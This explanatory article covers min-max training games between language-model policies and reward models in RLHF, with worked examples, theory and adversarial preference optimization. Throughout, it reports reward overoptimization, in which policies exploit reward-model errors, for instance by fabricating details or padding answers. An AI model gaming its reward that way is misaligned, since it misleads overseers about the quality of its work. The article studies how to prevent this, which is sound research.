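# Min-max games between language-model policies and reward models

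## Reward models and the samples they were not trained on

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its answers. Labellers compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and a second model, the reward model, learns from these comparisons to give any response a numerical score. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model so that its responses score higher. In this setting the language model is called the policy, meaning a probability distribution over responses to a prompt.

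In the standard method, the reward model stays fixed while the policy trains, and a policy that trains for long enough tends to find responses that score well without being good. Min-max games are a family of methods that keep training the reward model too. The reward model learns to score the policy's samples lower relative to reference responses, such as human answers, while the policy learns to raise the samples' scores. These methods are motivated by a weakness that fixed reward models show on responses unlike the ones labellers compared.

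### Fitting a reward model to comparisons

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained a model at OpenAI to summarize Reddit posts, and many later studies follow their method. They started with a language model trained to imitate human-written summaries, a stage called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). To make the reward model, they took an SFT model, added an output layer that produces a single number, and trained the result on human comparisons of summaries. They released nearly 65,000 of these comparisons.

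The fit rests on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It makes the probability that a labeller prefers response A to response B depend only on the difference between their scores:

P(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The Bradley-Terry loss for one comparison is minus the logarithm of the probability that the reward model's scores give to the labeller's choice. Suppose the reward model scores two summaries 2.0 and 0.5. The difference is 1.5, which means a labeller has about an 82% chance of preferring the first, according to the model. If the labeller chose the first, the loss is 0.20 and training changes little. If the labeller chose the second, the loss is 1.70, and the update pushes the two scores towards the opposite order.

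The loss depends only on the difference between two responses' scores, so scores of 12.0 and 10.5 give the same loss as 2.0 and 0.5. A score therefore means nothing on its own, and Stiennon and colleagues shifted theirs so that the human-written summaries averaged zero. The loss also contains no term for a response that nobody compared, so that response's score depends on how the network generalizes.

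### Optimizing against the score

Most of this work trains the policy with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm that samples responses, scores them, and shifts the policy in small steps towards those that scored better than expected. The quantity it maximizes is usually the score minus a penalty:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )

Here x is the prompt, y the response, π the policy, and π_ref the reference policy, a fixed model that is usually the SFT model. The logarithm, averaged over the policy's samples, is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from the reference policy, so the whole term is called the KL penalty. If β is 0.05, a response that training has made 100 times more likely loses 0.05 × ln 100, or about 0.23 points of reward. Stiennon and colleagues used the penalty to keep the policy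 from collapsing onto a single kind of output and to keep its outputs close to those the reward model was trained on. People preferred summaries from their 1.3-billion-parameter policy to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for summaries from a supervised model ten times the size.

Best-of-n sampling selects for high scores without training the policy. The system draws n responses to a prompt and returns the one that the reward model scores highest. The standard formula for its KL divergence from the original policy is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 1.8 for n = 16 and 4.5 for n = 256. Each further unit of KL requires nearly three times as many samples, so the method soon takes a lot of compute. Researchers like it because they can study the reward model's faults separately from the quirks of a training run.

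Direct preference optimization (DPO) removes the separate reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) starts from the exact form of the policy that maximizes the penalized reward, which is proportional to π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β). Solving for the reward gives β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Computing that term would require an infeasible sum over every possible response, but it cancels when one response's reward is subtracted from another's. Substituting this expression into the Bradley-Terry loss therefore gives a loss on the policy itself, which depends on the policy's probabilities for the preferred and rejected responses. Training needs only the recorded comparisons and no fresh samples.

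### Why test accuracy can mislead

The comparisons used to train a reward model usually contain responses from the SFT model. Reinforcement learning then changes the policy, and after several thousand updates its responses no longer resemble those in the comparison data. A test set does not reveal the reward model's errors on these new responses, because developers normally take it from the same pool as the training comparisons.

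*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) formalizes why a reward model can become less accurate as the policy moves away from the SFT model. Even with unlimited comparisons of SFT responses, training finds the reward parameters with the lowest loss on those responses, which generally differ from the parameters with the lowest loss on a later policy's responses. If the reward model could represent human judgment exactly, one set of parameters would be best everywhere. Because it cannot, training tolerates large errors on responses the SFT model rarely produces to reduce errors on common ones. In a toy version, the policy picks points on a plane and the reward model is a network with four hidden units. The reward model ranked the first policy's samples well, but its accuracy fell quickly as the policy moved,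 and true reward improved and then worsened.

Response length is a more familiar example. If longer answers are better among the compared responses, a reward model that scores only length will pass its test. The policy then keeps lengthening its answers past the point where this helps. Some of the bias is visible early. When labellers edited summaries to make them both better and shorter, the larger reward model of Stiennon and colleagues scored the edited version higher only 62.6% of the time, while other people preferred it 76.4% of the time.

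Two reward models with the same test accuracy can fail in opposite ways, so a developer can't predict the type of failure from accuracy alone. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained one reward model on a Qwen base model and one on a Llama base model, and matched them at 79.8% accuracy on held-out comparisons. The Qwen reward model gave high scores to confident, specific claims, and policies trained against it invented details about nonexistent studies, laws and companies in 97% to 100% of probes. Policies trained against the Llama reward model fabricated much less but left 67% or 98% of plain factual questions unanswered, depending on the policy's base model.

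Benchmarks of reward models have a similar limit. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 led to policies of about the same quality when used in PPO. Policy quality dropped sharply when the reward model and the policy came from different base models, or when the reward model had trained on different prompts from those used in PPO.

### The gold-reward experiment

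Stiennon and colleagues had already observed overoptimization, or reward hacking, in which continued training raises the learned score while true quality stalls or falls. They trained policies under progressively weaker KL penalties and asked human labellers to compare the resulting summaries with human-written ones. Light optimization improved the summaries, but further optimization made them worse even as the reward model predicted that they were better. Eventually, the reward model's scores became negatively correlated with human preference.

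Measuring the effect in detail takes far more labels than people can cheaply supply. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a reward model with six billion parameters to supply the labels, and treated its score as the truth. This gold reward model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring one as preferred. They used these labels to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, then optimized a policy against a small model and scored its samples with both. The policy's training raises the small model's score, called the proxy reward, and doesn't use the large model's score, called the gold reward. Nearly all the experiments on min-max games that report a gold score follow this design.

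Proxy reward kept climbing and gold reward rose, peaked and fell. With d standing for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, two simple curves fitted the gold score:

- best-of-n sampling: gold gain = d(a − b·d)
- reinforcement learning: gold gain = d(a − b·log d)

The constants a and b depend on the reward model. For best-of-n, the gain peaks at d = a/2b and falls to zero at twice that distance. Larger reward models had a smaller b, so their gain peaked at a larger d. Training on more comparisons also helped, though reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 scarcely beat chance. Larger policies did not overoptimize sooner.

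Gao and colleagues distinguished a shortfall in gold reward from a decline. Any noise in the score produces a shortfall, because selecting the highest-scoring responses favors those whose scores are too high. If the noise is independent of quality, normally distributed and as variable as quality itself, gold reward rises by half a point on average for each point of proxy reward and never falls. They attributed the decline mainly to responses outside the reward model's training distribution. The curves alone do not prove this, but it is consistent with Ackermann and colleagues' later direct measurements of accuracy.

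The design is limited, as its inventors acknowledged. A gold reward model is another language model with a scoring layer and may share some of the proxy's blind spots. The experiment also leaves out every case in which the labels themselves fail to capture what people want.

### What later experiments found

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, reproduced the pattern with openly available models. In some runs they also flipped a quarter of the labels, because human annotators typically agree only 60% to 75% of the time. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found the pattern in DPO and related methods, which have no explicit reward model. Quality still rises and then falls as the policy moves away from its reference. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes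 the same pattern for rewards based on written grading criteria. In its medical experiment, the gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the proxy climbed to 72%.

The amount of preference data limits how much a policy can gain from reward optimization. According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026), the achievable gain grows roughly with √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence allowed to the policy. The evidence is a proof in a simplified model and experiments with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M, which raises the limit by only about 40%. Letting the policy move further than the data supports does not increase the gain and may reduce it.

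Gold reward does not always decline under optimization. In the experiments of Wang and colleagues, which used a KL penalty throughout, it mostly levelled off and never fell more than a tenth of a standard deviation below its peak, although 41% to 66% of the final proxy gain was not matched by gold reward. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) explains why a reward model's errors alone do not determine how gold reward changes. A reward model that is wrong by the same constant everywhere still ranks all responses correctly, so best-of-n sampling cannot exploit the error, however large n is. What happens to gold reward depends on whether the errors favour the responses that optimization reaches. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) describes a judge whose average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy through all 100 steps of training. That run was short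 and its questions had an answer key, so it is weak evidence about open-ended writing, but it shows that a score can stay close to true accuracy as the policy changes.

### Remedies, with and without new comparisons

The most direct response is to collect new labels, but they are expensive. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) already included a variant that kept collecting human judgments on new samples and periodically retrained the reward model. If Gao and colleagues' curve holds in every round, splitting a run into k rounds adds b·d·log k to the final gold score, so each doubling of k adds the same amount.

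Ensembles of reward models need no further labels. Coste and colleagues trained five reward models on the same comparisons with different random seeds, and combined their scores by taking the average, by taking the lowest, or by subtracting a penalty for disagreement from the average. The last two methods rely on the models disagreeing where the comparisons provide little information. Both methods eliminated the decline for best-of-n sampling. For PPO they reduced it, and eliminated it when combined with a small KL penalty. Ensembles are still vulnerable to errors that all the members share, which earlier work cited by Wang and colleagues found to be common when the members have the same pretraining.

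KL penalties constrain the policy but do not correct the reward model's errors. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty acted like early stopping, giving no more gold reward at a given distance from the reference policy, although they warned that this might depend on their training settings. In Coste and colleagues' experiments, a single reward model needed a penalty weight of 0.2 to avoid overoptimization, which clearly reduced performance, while a conservative ensemble needed only 0.01. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, object that such penalties restrict the policy too much. This seems right as far as it goes, since the penalty discourages distance from the reference policy even where the reward model is accurate.

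The reward model can also be updated during policy training using only the existing comparisons. Ackermann and colleagues did this with importance weighting. They paused policy training at intervals and retrained the reward model on the original pairs, giving more weight to pairs that had become more likely under the current policy. If both responses in a pair have become twice as likely, the pair counts four times as much. On Reddit summaries, with a one-billion-parameter policy, a gold reward model scored 73.6% of outputs above the reference summary, compared with 62.9% for ordinary PPO.

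It is less clear how much of that gain comes from the reweighting. The full weights vary widely, so the experiments used them raised to the power 0.001, which turns a weight of 1,000 into about 1.007. The method also moved the KL penalty's reference point to the latest policy at each stage. In a comparison with one random seed, moving the reference point alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%.

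Reweighting can only change how much the responses that have already been compared count in training. A min-max game also gives the reward model unlabelled samples from the current policy and trains it to score them lower relative to the reference responses. This trains the reward model in the region where a fixed one goes wrong, without new comparisons. The risk is that an unlabelled sample may be good and still have its score lowered. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) also warn in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that policies and evaluators that adapt to each other often settle on shared blind spots.

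## The min-max objective and why it can prevent overoptimization

Ordinary RLHF fits the reward model first and optimizes the policy afterwards. A min-max game joins the two steps in one objective, which the policy raises and the reward model lowers:

max over π, min over r:  S(π, r) + λ · L(r)

S(π, r) = average of r(x, y) over policy samples y − average of r(x, y′) over reference responses y′

S is the relative score, and L is the average Bradley-Terry loss on the recorded comparisons. In the data-fit term, λ · L(r), the positive weight λ controls how closely the reward model must keep to the labellers' choices. This term doesn't involve the policy, so the policy still maximizes its score. The reward model has to balance a low relative score for the current samples against a good fit to the comparisons. Lowering a response's score raises the loss if the comparisons determine that score,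 but not otherwise. The reward model can therefore lower the scores that the comparisons leave undetermined without fitting the data any worse, and the responses with those scores are the ones that a policy in ordinary RLHF tends to exploit.

Versions of the objective differ in their reference responses and in the policies they allow. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (Xu, Kang and colleagues, 2025) takes the reference responses from the SFT model and considers only policies that best-of-n sampling can produce. *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) allows any policy, adds a KL penalty, and, in its experiments, uses the preferred responses in the dataset as references.

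### What each part does

The objective includes reference responses because the Bradley-Terry loss stays the same when every score shifts by the same amount. If the objective contained only the policy's average score, the reward model could lower it without limit by subtracting a constant from every score, and this would affect good and bad policies equally. Subtracting a constant doesn't change the policy's score relative to the references, so the reward model can lower that relative score only by changing how the policy's samples compare with the references.

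Without the data-fit term, the reward model could score the policy's samples below the references regardless of what labellers preferred. The policy could avoid this only by producing samples that no available reward model could distinguish from the references, so the game would reduce to imitation. Without the relative score, the reward model's objective would reduce to that of ordinary RLHF. The policy also has to keep changing during the game, or something has to simulate those changes, because a reward model trained only against the SFT model's samples would learn nothing about the responses that later policies produce.

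An older method by Zhan and colleagues, described in *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Kang and Oh, 2025), applies the idea more directly. It judges each policy by the lowest relative score the policy gets from any reward model whose loss is within a fixed margin of the lowest possible loss. For neural networks, nobody can search that set of reward models exactly. The penalized objective is easier to optimize because gradient descent can lower S + λ · L directly, and its solution has a similar property. As Xu and colleagues point out, no reward model that fits the comparisons at least as well as the minimizing one can give the same policy a lower relative score, because its S + λ · L would then be lower.

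The choice of λ, the multiplier on the Bradley-Terry loss, matters. Kang and Oh warn that adding this loss without a suitable multiplier does not guarantee efficient use of the data. After fitting an ordinary reward model, they replace the loss with a penalty on the absolute change in the score difference within each pair of recorded behaviours. Liu and colleagues and Xu and colleagues keep the Bradley-Terry loss and obtain guarantees by making λ grow with the square root of the number of comparisons. In practice, developers have to guess λ. Xu and colleagues took the value used in their experiments, λ = 10, from earlier work on DPO instead of calculating it from their theorem.

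### Relative pessimism in offline reinforcement learning

The game comes from offline reinforcement learning, where an algorithm learns from a fixed record of past behaviour. An algorithm that can act in its environment often benefits from optimism, which means overrating unfamiliar actions so that it tries them and learns from the results. An offline algorithm never gets those results, so it is pessimistic and underrates unfamiliar actions. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual method, which lowers each value estimate by a penalty that grows with the estimate's uncertainty. More generally, pessimism means judging a policy by a low reward estimate that still agrees with the data.

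Uncertainty is hard to estimate for a large neural network. *Adversarially Trained Actor Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Xie and colleagues, 2022) avoids this problem by training a second model to find the low estimate. The policy competes with this model, called the critic, which predicts the total future reward of an action. The critic minimizes the policy's predicted value relative to that of the behaviour policy, which produced the data. Its training objective also penalizes predictions that are inconsistent with the recorded rewards and transitions. The policy moves first, and the critic responds with the least favourable prediction consistent with the data.

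Cheng and colleagues call this relative pessimism, as opposed to absolute pessimism, which minimizes the policy's value without subtracting anything. They proved that with relative pessimism the learned policy is no worse than the behaviour policy, whatever the weight on the consistency penalty. The proof assumes unlimited data, a critic that can represent every policy's true value, and a policy class that includes the behaviour policy. Absolute pessimism gives this protection only for well-chosen weights. On one control task, the relative version beat the behaviour policy for weights from 0.01 to 10, while the absolute version beat it only for a narrow range of weights. With a weight of zero, the relative version resembles imitation of the behaviour policy, so zero is a safe place to start tuning.

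The same argument works for human comparisons. Let r* be the true reward, and suppose that it is among the reward models the minimization can choose. For any policy, the minimum over all reward models is then no higher than the value that r* gives:

min over r of [S(π, r) + λ · L(r)] ≤ S(π, r*) + λ · L(r*)

Since λ · L(r*) is constant, the left-hand side gives a lower bound on the policy's true relative score, up to that constant. A policy that increases the left-hand side therefore increases this bound. The proxy reward in ordinary RLHF provides no such bound.

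The floor also limits how much worse than the reference responses the policy can be. A policy that reproduces those responses has a relative score of zero under every reward model, so its minimum is λ times the lowest achievable loss. The policy that solves the game has a minimum at least this high, so its true relative score cannot fall below zero by more than λ · (L(r*) − lowest loss). This limit is zero with unlimited comparisons, because r* then has the lowest loss. In a finite sample, some other reward model usually fits slightly better by chance, so a small shortfall is possible.

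### A worked example with three responses

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses. Labellers compared A with B many times and preferred A three times out of four, but nobody compared C with anything. The reward model has two adjustable numbers:

r(A) = w₁,  r(B) = 0,  r(C) = w₁ + w₂

Here w₁ is A's lead over B, and w₂ is C's lead over A. Odds of 3 to 1 give w₁ = ln 3, or about 1.10. The loss does not depend on w₂ and stays at 0.56, so only the model's own range, say from −2 to 2, limits w₂.

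An ordinary fit leaves w₂ wherever initialization and the training procedure put it. If w₂ ends up at 2, C scores 3.10 and the policy learns to produce C every time. But the true w₂ might be −2, which would make C worth −0.90, less than B, and more comparisons of A with B would not reveal this.

Now suppose the two models play the game with A as the reference response. While the policy produces C, the relative score is r(C) − r(A), which equals w₂. The reward model can lower w₂ without any loss of fit, so C's score falls from 3.10 towards 1.10, where C ties with A. Just below that point, the policy does better by producing A. The policy sample and the reference response are then the same, so the relative score is zero for every w₂ and C's score stops falling. Throughout, w₁ stays at 1.10. If the policy still produces C occasionally, for example because a KL penalty prevents it from dropping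 C entirely, the game still pushes C's score down slightly.

Comparisons that favour C would protect it. Suppose half of the data now compares C with A, and labellers preferred C three times out of four. The ordinary fit gives w₂ = 1.10. In the game, the reward model lowers w₂ until the gain in relative score equals the added loss:

1 + (λ/2) · (σ(w₂) − 0.75) = 0

With λ = 20, this gives σ(w₂) = 0.65, so w₂ is 0.62. C's score drops from 2.20 to 1.72 but is still above A's 1.10, so the policy keeps producing C. If λ is below 8, the data-fit term is too weak, and the game lowers C's score until it ties with A's, even though labellers preferred C.

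A KL penalty handles this example less well. Liu and colleagues use a similar example in which the reference policy produces three responses 45%, 45% and 10% of the time. With those probabilities and w₂ = 2, the penalized policy here produces C more often than A unless the penalty weight β exceeds about 1.33. At that weight it still produces C 41% of the time and B 18% of the time. The penalty reduces C only because the reference policy rarely produces it, and it also limits the shift from B to A that the data support.

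DPO is no safer in their example, where the data contain only one comparison, in which the first response beat the second. The DPO loss is minimized whenever the policy gives the second response zero probability, no matter how it divides the remaining probability. A policy can therefore minimize the loss while producing the third response, which was never compared, half of the time.

The effect of λ is easier to see when the reference responses are not all the best ones. Leave C out, and let the references be half A and half B. A policy that produces A with probability a has a relative score of (a − ½) · w₁. Solving the game for different weights gives:

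| λ | A's lead over B in the solution | How often the policy produces A |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 0 | 75% |
| 2 | 0 | 100% |
| 10 | 0.85 | 100% |
| Ordinary fit | 1.10 | 100% |

At λ = 0 the policy copies the references, and at λ = 1 it moves only halfway towards the better response. At λ = 10 the reward model underestimates A's lead but still ranks A first, so the policy always chooses A.

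### Coverage and over-pessimism

The three-response game produces A whether C is really good or bad. If the true w₂ is 2, C is worth 3.10, and the policy gives up two points of reward by producing A:

| True w₂ | Policy from the ordinary fit (produces C) | Policy from the game (produces A) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.10 | 1.10 |
| −2 | −0.90 | 1.10 |

Both possibilities fit the recorded comparisons equally well, so no method that uses only those comparisons can tell them apart. Avoiding good options because the data contain little about them is called over-pessimism, a drawback that *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* acknowledges for pessimistic methods in general.

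Whether this drawback is acceptable depends on how good uncompared responses usually are. If w₂ were as likely to be 2 as −2, A and C would have the same expected reward, and the game would reduce risk without improving average reward. Pessimism improves average reward only if responses far from the data tend to be worse than the references. This seems likely for language models, since most strings of text are poor answers to any given prompt, and gold reward falls in Gao and colleagues' experiments when policies move far enough from where they started.

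Coverage describes how far the data limit these errors. To find out how well a dataset covers a policy π, consider every reward model r in the class and calculate two quantities:

- how far r underestimates the policy's relative score: S(π, r*) − S(π, r)
- how far r is wrong about score differences on the compared pairs, as a root-mean-square error

The coverage coefficient C(π) is the largest ratio of the underestimate to the pair error, or zero if no reward model underestimates the policy. A small coefficient means that no reward model can seriously underestimate the policy without also being wrong about pairs that labellers compared. Xu and colleagues omit the square root from their definition, but their proof relies on a bound from Liu and colleagues, who include it.

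When the references are half A and half B, the coefficient for always producing A is ½, because an error in w₁ affects the relative score half as much as it affects the compared pairs. The coefficient for always producing C is infinite unless C's true reward is already the lowest in the range, because a reward model can score A and B correctly and still score C too low.

Only underestimates count in this definition, because the game deals with overestimates. This is the main theoretical advantage of pessimism. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) compares a pessimistic policy with a greedy one, which produces the response with the highest fitted reward. The guarantee for the greedy policy requires data on every response that some reward model in the class would rank first, while the guarantee for the pessimistic policy requires data only on the best response. However, pessimism is harder to implement.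 In the three-response example, the greedy policy needs comparisons involving C even if C is terrible, because a reward model with a positive w₂ ranks it first.

### Which model moves first

In the max-min objective at the start of this section, the policy commits first and the reward model responds with the scores that are worst for that policy. Many algorithms instead solve the min-max problem, in which the reward model commits first and the policy responds. Responding second is never a disadvantage, so the max-min value is either lower than the min-max value or equal to it.

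The two-response game with λ = 1 shows both cases. Suppose the policy must always produce the same response. If it goes first, its best choice is A, the reward model then scores A 1.10 points below B, and the objective is 0.56. If the reward model goes first, its best choice is to score A and B equally, and the objective is 0.69. The order matters because the reward model can lower the score of a response once the policy has committed to it. If the policy can mix responses, producing A 75% of the time and B 25% of the time guarantees 0.69 in either order.

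Liu and colleagues give conditions under which the two orders have the same value. The reward-model class must be compact, which roughly means that it is bounded and contains its limits. Also, for any two reward models and any weighting of them, the class must contain a third whose objective is no higher than the weighted average of theirs against every policy. Linear reward models, which are weighted sums of fixed features, meet this condition. Neural networks of a fixed size generally do not, since a single network of that size usually cannot compute the average of two networks' outputs. The condition is therefore an idealization for language models.

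Even when the max-min and min-max problems have equal values, a policy that is optimal for the min-max reward model may not solve the max-min problem. For example, when the reward model scores A and B equally, always producing B does as well as the 75–25 mixture, although labellers liked B less. A KL penalty removes such ties because it leaves exactly one best policy for each reward model. Liu and colleagues prove that, with the penalty and the conditions above, the best policy for the min-max reward model also solves the max-min problem. This result lets them turn the game into a single loss on the policy.

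Xu and colleagues omit the KL penalty because, they argue, a game is already pessimistic enough without it. Their argument is reasonable, but omitting the penalty gives up the result that connects the two orders. Their restriction to best-of-n policies does not restore that result, because a mixture of two best-of-n policies is not in general a best-of-n policy.

### The performance guarantee

Theorem 3.3 of Xu and colleagues compares the policy from the game with any other best-of-n policy that the data cover. The theorem assumes the following:

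- The labellers' choices follow the Bradley-Terry model with a true reward r*.
- The reward-model class contains r*, and every reward in the class lies between −R and R.
- The comparison policy π has a finite coverage coefficient C(π).
- λ has the value that the theorem prescribes, which grows with √N, where N is the number of comparisons.

Let π̂ be the best-of-n policy for the reward model that solves the game, and let V(π) be the average true reward of a policy. With probability at least 1 − δ:

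V(π) − V(π̂) ≤ (1 + e^R)² · (C(π)² + 1) · √(6H) / (4√N)

H = log(M/δ) measures the size of the reward-model class, where M is the number of reward models needed to approximate every member of the class closely. The policy from the game is nearly as good as any policy that the comparisons cover well, and quadrupling the number of comparisons halves the possible shortfall. The theorem gives no guarantee relative to policies that the data do not cover, such as the one that always produces a truly excellent C.

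The reason is easiest to follow in the max-min order. The solution π̂ has the highest floor of any policy, and the true reward is one of the candidates in the minimization. Combining these two facts gives:

V(π) − V(π̂) ≤ max over r of [ S(π, r*) − S(π, r) − λ · (L(r) − L(r*)) ]

The right-hand side is large only if some reward model underrates π by a lot while fitting the comparisons almost as well as the true reward does. Coverage rules this out because any reward model that seriously underrates a covered policy is also wrong about compared pairs, so its loss is higher, and λ multiplies the difference.

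Xu and colleagues state their theorem for the min-max order, but one step of their proof also requires the final reward model to be the worst case for the final policy. This holds at a saddle point, where neither model can improve its own result by changing alone, but a min-max solution doesn't have to be a saddle point. In the two-response game with λ = 1, the min-max reward model scores A and B equally, and always producing A is a best response to it. Against that policy, however, the reward model could still lower the objective from 0.69 to 0.56. The theorem is therefore best read as a guarantee for saddle points, which training may not find because alternating updates can cycle around a solution without settling.

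The bound can also be very loose. The factor (1 + e^R)² is about 13.8 for R = 1 and about 22,300 for R = 5. It grows this quickly because people's choices reveal little about the size of a large difference in quality. Raising one response's score by 0.1 changes the predicted preference by 2.5 percentage points when the two responses score the same, but by only about 0.0005 percentage points when their scores already differ by 10, which is too small to detect with any realistic number of labels.

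Suppose there are 65,000 comparisons, roughly as many as Stiennon and colleagues released, with C(π) = 1 and H = 10. For R = 1, the bound is 0.21, on a scale where two policies can differ by at most 2. For R = 5, the bound is 339, which is uninformative because two policies can differ by at most 10. Reducing it to 1 would take about 7.5 billion comparisons. H = 10 is also low, because standard estimates of H for neural networks grow with the number of parameters, and reward models often have billions. The theorem is useful for showing which policies the game can compete with and how the shortfall shrinks with more data, but not for certifying a particular training run.

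Liu and colleagues prove nearly the same bound for their max-min objective, with rewards between 0 and R. Their bound has an additional term, the KL divergence between the comparison policy and the reference policy, divided by √N. Xu and colleagues cite this term as evidence that the KL penalty causes over-pessimism. Its effect is fairly mild, though, since the term is about 0.39 when the KL divergence is 100 and N is 65,000 comparisons, and it shrinks at the same rate as the rest of the bound.

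The assumption that the class contains the true reward is harder to defend. Ackermann and colleagues attribute the declining accuracy of fixed reward models to its failure. If no available reward model matches human judgment everywhere, the class may contain nothing close to the true reward, and the minimum is no longer a reliable lower bound on the policy's true reward. The game may still help because it lowers the scores of whatever the policy is currently exploiting, but the case for it then rests on experiments.

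### Errors that only new labels can reveal

A different min-max objective aims directly at the reward model's errors. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, study simulators, which are learned models of an environment in which a policy can train. Policies exploit a simulator's mistakes much as they exploit a reward model's. The proposed game has one player look for the policy whose value in the simulator differs most from its value in the real environment, while the other player adjusts the simulator to reduce that difference. The RLHF version of this objective is:

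min over r, max over π:  | true reward of π − reward of π according to r |

For a simulator, developers can measure the difference by collecting data from the real environment. Dann and colleagues did this in five control environments, choosing new data where the simulator's error was largest. Compared with ordinary fitting to the initial data, this reduced prediction error in the most sensitive regions by a factor of 1.55 to 2.20. In the pendulum environment, the average error over all states rose because more of the simulator's limited capacity went to the sensitive regions. None of the experiments involved a language model.

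In RLHF, nobody can calculate this objective from existing data, because the reward error on a new response is unknown until a person judges it. Dann and colleagues therefore collect human feedback during training. The policy maximizes the current reward model, people judge its samples, and their judgments join the training data. In the three-response example, the policy would produce C, labellers would compare it with A, and the reward model would learn the sign of w₂. C would then keep its high score only if it was a good response.

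The relative-score game lowers C in both cases. It assumes that a response labellers haven't compared is no better than the reference. This saves labels, but the result then depends on the quality of the reference responses. If the references are mediocre, the assumption will often be wrong once the policy has become better than them. The data-fit term can correct it only where labellers compared similar responses.

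*The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) also trains the reward model on the policy's samples, but without deliberately lowering their scores. The reward model is trained to reduce its ranking and calibration errors on those samples, while the policy is trained to find responses that expose such errors and to stay close to its reference policy. The paper proves that once overoptimization has begun, and under certain local conditions, a policy update that raises reward also raises the reward model's loss. Ordinary reward maximization therefore already finds examples that are useful for correcting the reward model. Unlike the relative-score game, this method still needs some information about how the new samples should rank to make the correction.

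## Adversarial preference optimization

*Adversarial Preference Optimization* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2023) appears to have been the first paper to state the full min-max game for aligning language models. Cheng and Yang's group, at Tencent AI Lab, is different from the Cheng and colleagues who proposed relative pessimism. The group posted its method, APO, in November 2023 and published a revised version with more experiments in the Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics in August 2024. The results are now historical, since they come from seven-billion-parameter models trained with help from GPT-4, which was considered the best model available in 2023.

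### The objective and its two constraints

APO's reference responses are called golden responses, and ideally people write them. The objective is the relative score from the previous section, with a limit on each model:

min over r, max over π:  average r over policy samples − average r over golden responses

subject to  KL(π ‖ π_ref) < η₁  and  KL(P ‖ Q_r) < η₂

P is the probability that labellers prefer one response to another, and Q_r is the reward model's prediction of that probability from the Bradley-Terry formula. The first constraint keeps the policy close to the reference policy, and the second keeps the reward model's predictions close to the labellers' choices. The second constraint is another form of the data-fit term, because KL(P ‖ Q_r) equals the expected Bradley-Terry loss minus the entropy of the labellers' choices. This entropy is the loss that would remain if every prediction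 were exactly right. It does not depend on the reward model, so limiting the divergence limits the loss.

For example, if labellers prefer A to B three times out of four, the entropy is 0.56. Setting η₂ to 0.05 allows any reward model with a loss below 0.61. Such a model could lower A's score only until its predicted preference for A fell from 75% to about 60%.

In training, Cheng and colleagues turned both limits into penalties, with weights β₁ for the policy and β₂ for the reward model. The weight β₂ corresponds to λ in the general objective.

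The design comes from generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which a generator learns to produce samples that a discriminator cannot tell from real data. Earlier imitation-learning methods also trained a policy against a discriminator, including for text. Cheng and colleagues point out that those methods did not explicitly constrain the discriminator, whereas APO requires it to agree with human preferences.

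### The loss used in training

Cheng and colleagues did not train the reward model on the difference in average scores. They paired each golden response with a policy sample for the same prompt, treated the golden response as the winner, and applied the Bradley-Terry loss to the pair. The reward model's full loss, equation 17 in the revised version, is:

loss(r) = L(r; golden–sample pairs) + β₂ · L(r; human comparisons)

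They made this change to stabilize training, and a small example shows why it helps. Suppose that the golden response is always G, the policy always produces S, and all the human comparisons are between these two, with a fraction p of labellers preferring G. The reward model that minimizes each objective then predicts that G wins with the following probability:

- difference in average scores: p + 1/β₂
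- Bradley-Terry loss on the pairs: p + (1 − p)/(1 + β₂)

The first version of the work used β₂ = 10. With this value, if labellers are evenly split, the original objective moves the prediction from 50% to 60%, while the replacement moves it to 54.5%. If 95% of labellers prefer G, the original objective would require a probability above 1, so training would widen the score gap indefinitely, while the replacement settles at 95.5%. The original objective pushes the two scores apart with constant force, but the force from the Bradley-Terry loss weakens as the gap grows.

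After the replacement, the policy still maximizes its average score but the reward model minimizes a different quantity, so the guarantees for the min-max objective do not carry over directly. The replacement also turns the relative score into a set of labels that each mark the golden response as better, and nobody checks these labels.

### One round of training

A round updates each model once while the other stays fixed:

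1. The policy generates four responses to each of the 20,000 prompts that have a golden response.
2. Pairing each sample with the golden response for its prompt gives about 80,000 pairs.
3. The reward model trains for one pass over these pairs and the 20,000 human comparisons for the same prompts.
4. The policy generates four responses to each of 66,000 other prompts, and the updated reward model scores them.
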